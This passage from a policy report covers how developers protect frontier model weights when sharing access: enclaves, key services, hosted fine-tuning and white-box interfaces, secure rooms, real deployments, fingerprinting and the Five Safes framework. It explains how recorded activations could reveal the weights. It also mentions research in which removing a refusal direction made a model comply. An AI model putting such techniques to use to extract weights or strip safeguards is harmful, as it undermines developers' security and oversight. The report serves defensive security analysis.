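The developer also has to trust the approved program. The hardware shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, and a bug could leak the weights. Both sides can read the source code, but whoever compiles it could insert hidden code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a build process in which each side compiles the same code separately and checks that the results are identical. The developer must also cancel approval for old versions, or an attacker could run one with a known flaw and get the key.

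The people who control the key service are another weak point. If the service runs in an ordinary cloud account, someone who takes over an administrator's login can edit the rules and release the key to themselves without attacking the enclave.

The hardest problem is physical access. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), enclave designs have increasingly given up resistance to physical attacks in favor of speed, so users have to trust whoever houses the machine. SecurityWeek reported that university researchers with physical access had broken the protections on Intel and AMD processors, with a method that could also compromise NVIDIA's.

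In a cloud data centre, the cloud company guards the hardware. When the machine is in the recipient's building, the recipient has the physical access these attacks need. An enclave is therefore weakest against a recipient that wants the weights and has skilled engineers.

The protection is much stronger against carelessness. A misconfigured folder would expose only an encrypted file, and an employee who wanted to post the weights online would have nothing readable to post. This is a large improvement, because most of the failures described so far involved mistakes or people with ordinary access. But recipients with the same hardware also share its flaws, so one new attack could put every copy at risk.

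Current enclaves may not be enough for the most dangerous models. RAND's SL4 and SL5 require the enclave to resist physical attacks and the encryption key to be created and kept inside it. An attacker could also take the encrypted file and wait for someone to steal the key or break the encryption. This risk matters less for a model that will be obsolete in two years than for one whose dangerous abilities will still be useful then.

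### Working on weights that stay with the developer

Hosted fine-tuning lets people change a model without receiving its weights. With Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, users supply their own data, training procedure and loss function (the score that training tries to reduce). The company argues that this provides most of the benefits of open weights. It accepts that fine-tuning allows more misuse than chat does, but it can monitor customers and cut them off.

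Hosted white-box access goes further. A researcher might tell the server to record the model's activations while it reads a thousand sentences, or to change some of them and see how the answers shift. The weights stay where they are, but the results can give them away. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to get a new list, y = Wx. If both lists have d numbers, then d suitable pairs of x and y are enough to solve for the whole table:

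$$W = YX^{-1}$$

Here the columns of X and Y are the recorded inputs and outputs. A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million weights, and 10,000 exact input-output pairs would reveal all of them. Rounding makes this harder in practice, but a developer should still limit how many raw activations leave the server. Many experiments need only a summary, such as how accurately the activations predict whether a statement is true.

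Researchers can use almost any method in a supervised secure room, like the isolated one that RAND allows at SL3. Statistical agencies have long used such rooms for confidential records, and their staff typically check researchers' results before anything leaves.

A small drive could hold a frontier model, so the supervisors have to be good at searching people. Researchers in other countries may also be unable to travel to a room for months of work.

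### Who holds the weights in real deployments?

Three deployments of frontier models show how differently developers have handled customers with sensitive work.

| Deployment | Where the model runs | Who controls the weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | The laboratory's own supercomputer, on a classified network | The laboratory has the copy |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Servers on the customer's premises, with or without an outside connection | The customer houses the machines, but enclaves are meant to stop it from reading the weights |
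| OpenAI's models for the Department of War | The cloud only | OpenAI doesn't put the models on the department's field devices, and it runs the safeguards |

Scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories share the model at Los Alamos. Keating reports that they use it from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT, so few of them should need access to the weights file. But neither Keating's report nor the announcement from Los Alamos National Laboratory mentions an enclave or a key that OpenAI could withdraw. The protections they describe are the laboratory's closed network and the armed delivery, so OpenAI still seems to rely heavily on the recipient. Moving the supercomputer to the secure network also cut off several research projects.

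Google's approach depends more on hardware. Shirodkar (2025), a Google vice president, announced that customers would be able to run Gemini on Blackwell systems in their own buildings. According to The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*, NVIDIA's enclaves protect the Gemini models as well as the customer's questions and fine-tuning data.

The offline version loses one advantage of an enclave, Google's ability to cancel access remotely the day it learns of a problem. A machine with no outside connection can't contact a key service at Google, so something on the customer's site has to release the key. Google could presumably still make the key expire.

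OpenAI chose hosted access for its agreement with the Department of War. *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that hosting lets the company run and update its own classifiers and independently check that the department respects agreed limits. OpenAI couldn't do that on the disconnected machine at Los Alamos.

### Fingerprinting each copy

Fingerprinting makes each recipient's copy of the weights slightly different, so the developer can tell which recipient a leaked copy came from. It doesn't limit what a recipient can do with the weights.

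The simplest fingerprint is an identifier stored in the file, like AlphaFold 3's, but anyone who finds it can delete it. A fingerprint in the weights themselves is harder to remove. The developer raises or lowers a secret selection of weights by amounts too small to affect the model's answers, and the pattern of changes identifies the recipient. The developer can also train each copy to give a particular odd answer to a secret question, then use that question to test a suspicious model, even one available only through an API.

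Further training or compression can blur these marks, so the developer has to accept imperfect matches and may accuse the wrong recipient. For example, if each of 100 recipients has a random pattern of 40 ups and downs, and the developer accepts any match of at least 32, a completely scrambled pattern would match some recipient by chance about 0.9% of the time. With 80 marks and a threshold of 64, this would happen about three times in a million.

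Two recipients can also compare their copies and see where the weights differ, which shows them where at least some of the marks are. Developers can design patterns that still work when a few recipients collude, but these patterns need more marks.

Even a perfect fingerprint can only identify which copy of the weights leaked. The laboratory that received that copy may have leaked it or had it stolen. The laboratory could also claim that the leak came from the developer, if the developer kept a duplicate of the marked file. An outside body could hold the records to help settle such disputes.

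Fingerprinting can deter leaks but not prevent them, as the leak of Mistral's watermarked model showed. It is also of little use against a thief who keeps the weights private, because the developer never gets a copy to examine.

### The Five Safes

The Five Safes framework helps in deciding how to combine these protections. Britain's Office for National Statistics developed it in the early 2000s for giving researchers access to confidential data, and many data archives now use it. It divides the decision about access into five questions, each of which has an equivalent for weights.

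| Part | Question for research data | Question for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Will the researchers follow the rules? | Will the recipient's staff protect the weights? |
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Is the purpose legitimate, and does it require this access? |
| Safe settings | Does the workplace prevent unauthorised use? | Can anyone there copy the weights? |
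| Safe data | Could someone identify a person from the records? | How much harm could the model do if it leaked? |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results reveal anyone's details? | Could the results reveal weights or dangerous information? |

The framework treats these as controls to adjust together, so a strict answer to one question can make up for a looser answer to another. An agency can publish a table of national averages for anyone to use because the data are already safe. It might allow access to detailed tax records only in a secure room, where the setting and the output checks provide most of the protection. Similarly, a developer could set easier terms for a smaller model, or for one that was not trained on the most dangerous material.

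For weights, the trade between people and settings looks like this:

$$\text{chance of a loss} = P(\text{someone tries or slips}) \times P(\text{the setting fails to stop it})$$

Suppose a laboratory has a 2% chance each year that someone tries to take the weights or makes a serious mistake. If its server stops half of these incidents, the yearly chance of a loss is 1%. A secure room that stops 95% of them would keep the chance at 1% even for a group with a 20% chance of an incident. The developer could therefore give secure-room access to a new laboratory with no track record, or to an independent researcher, even though it would have to reject them if access meant being sent a copy of the weights.

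A controlled setting protects better against carelessness than against hostility. A room that stops 95% of ordinary mistakes might stop a much smaller share of attempts by a trained spy, and an enclave offers less protection against someone who can take the machine apart. A stricter setting therefore justifies easing the requirements for wealth, affiliation and professional experience, but not dropping checks on who owns or funds the applicant and what it wants the model for.

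UK Biobank's breach shows what can happen when one part is missing: its platform was a safer setting, but nobody checked the outputs.

### What research do these arrangements still block?

Every arrangement that protects the weights also rules out some work.

| Arrangement | What it supports | What it still blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training on new data or towards a new objective | Studying activations, unless the provider also offers that |
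| Hosted white-box access | Reading and changing activations, and using gradients | Methods the interface doesn't support, and work on data that can't leave the user's site |
| Supervised room | Almost any method that the room's computers can run | Remote collaboration, and taking away large sets of raw results |
| Enclave on the recipient's site | Using the model on private data | Studying or changing the model in ways the approved program doesn't allow |
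| Ordinary copy on an isolated machine | Any method, including on classified data | Easy collaboration with outsiders, and live monitoring by the developer |

Some of the lost work is important for safety. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. In one experiment, they found a single direction in a model's activations that controlled whether it refused, and removing that direction made the model comply. Researchers could run this experiment in a secure room or through a good white-box interface, but not through an enclave that only takes in questions and sends out answers.

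Developers could approve an enclave program that includes research tools, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list research on model internals among the possible uses. But each new tool is another way for information about the weights to leak, so someone has to audit each tool first. That would be slow for researchers who write new code every day.

Evaluators want deeper access than they now get, such as the white-box interfaces Charnock and colleagues proposed. Hurel and colleagues describe a standoff in which developers limit access because of security concerns, while evaluators lack the information they need for good assessments.

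A developer could let researchers repeat old experiments on a hosted model by promising to keep particular versions available for a set period. It would be harder to satisfy an evaluator who doesn't trust the developer to run the evaluator's experiments honestly. Attestation could help by proving which program ran, and the attestation report could include a hash of the weights to show that the developer tested the same model it released.
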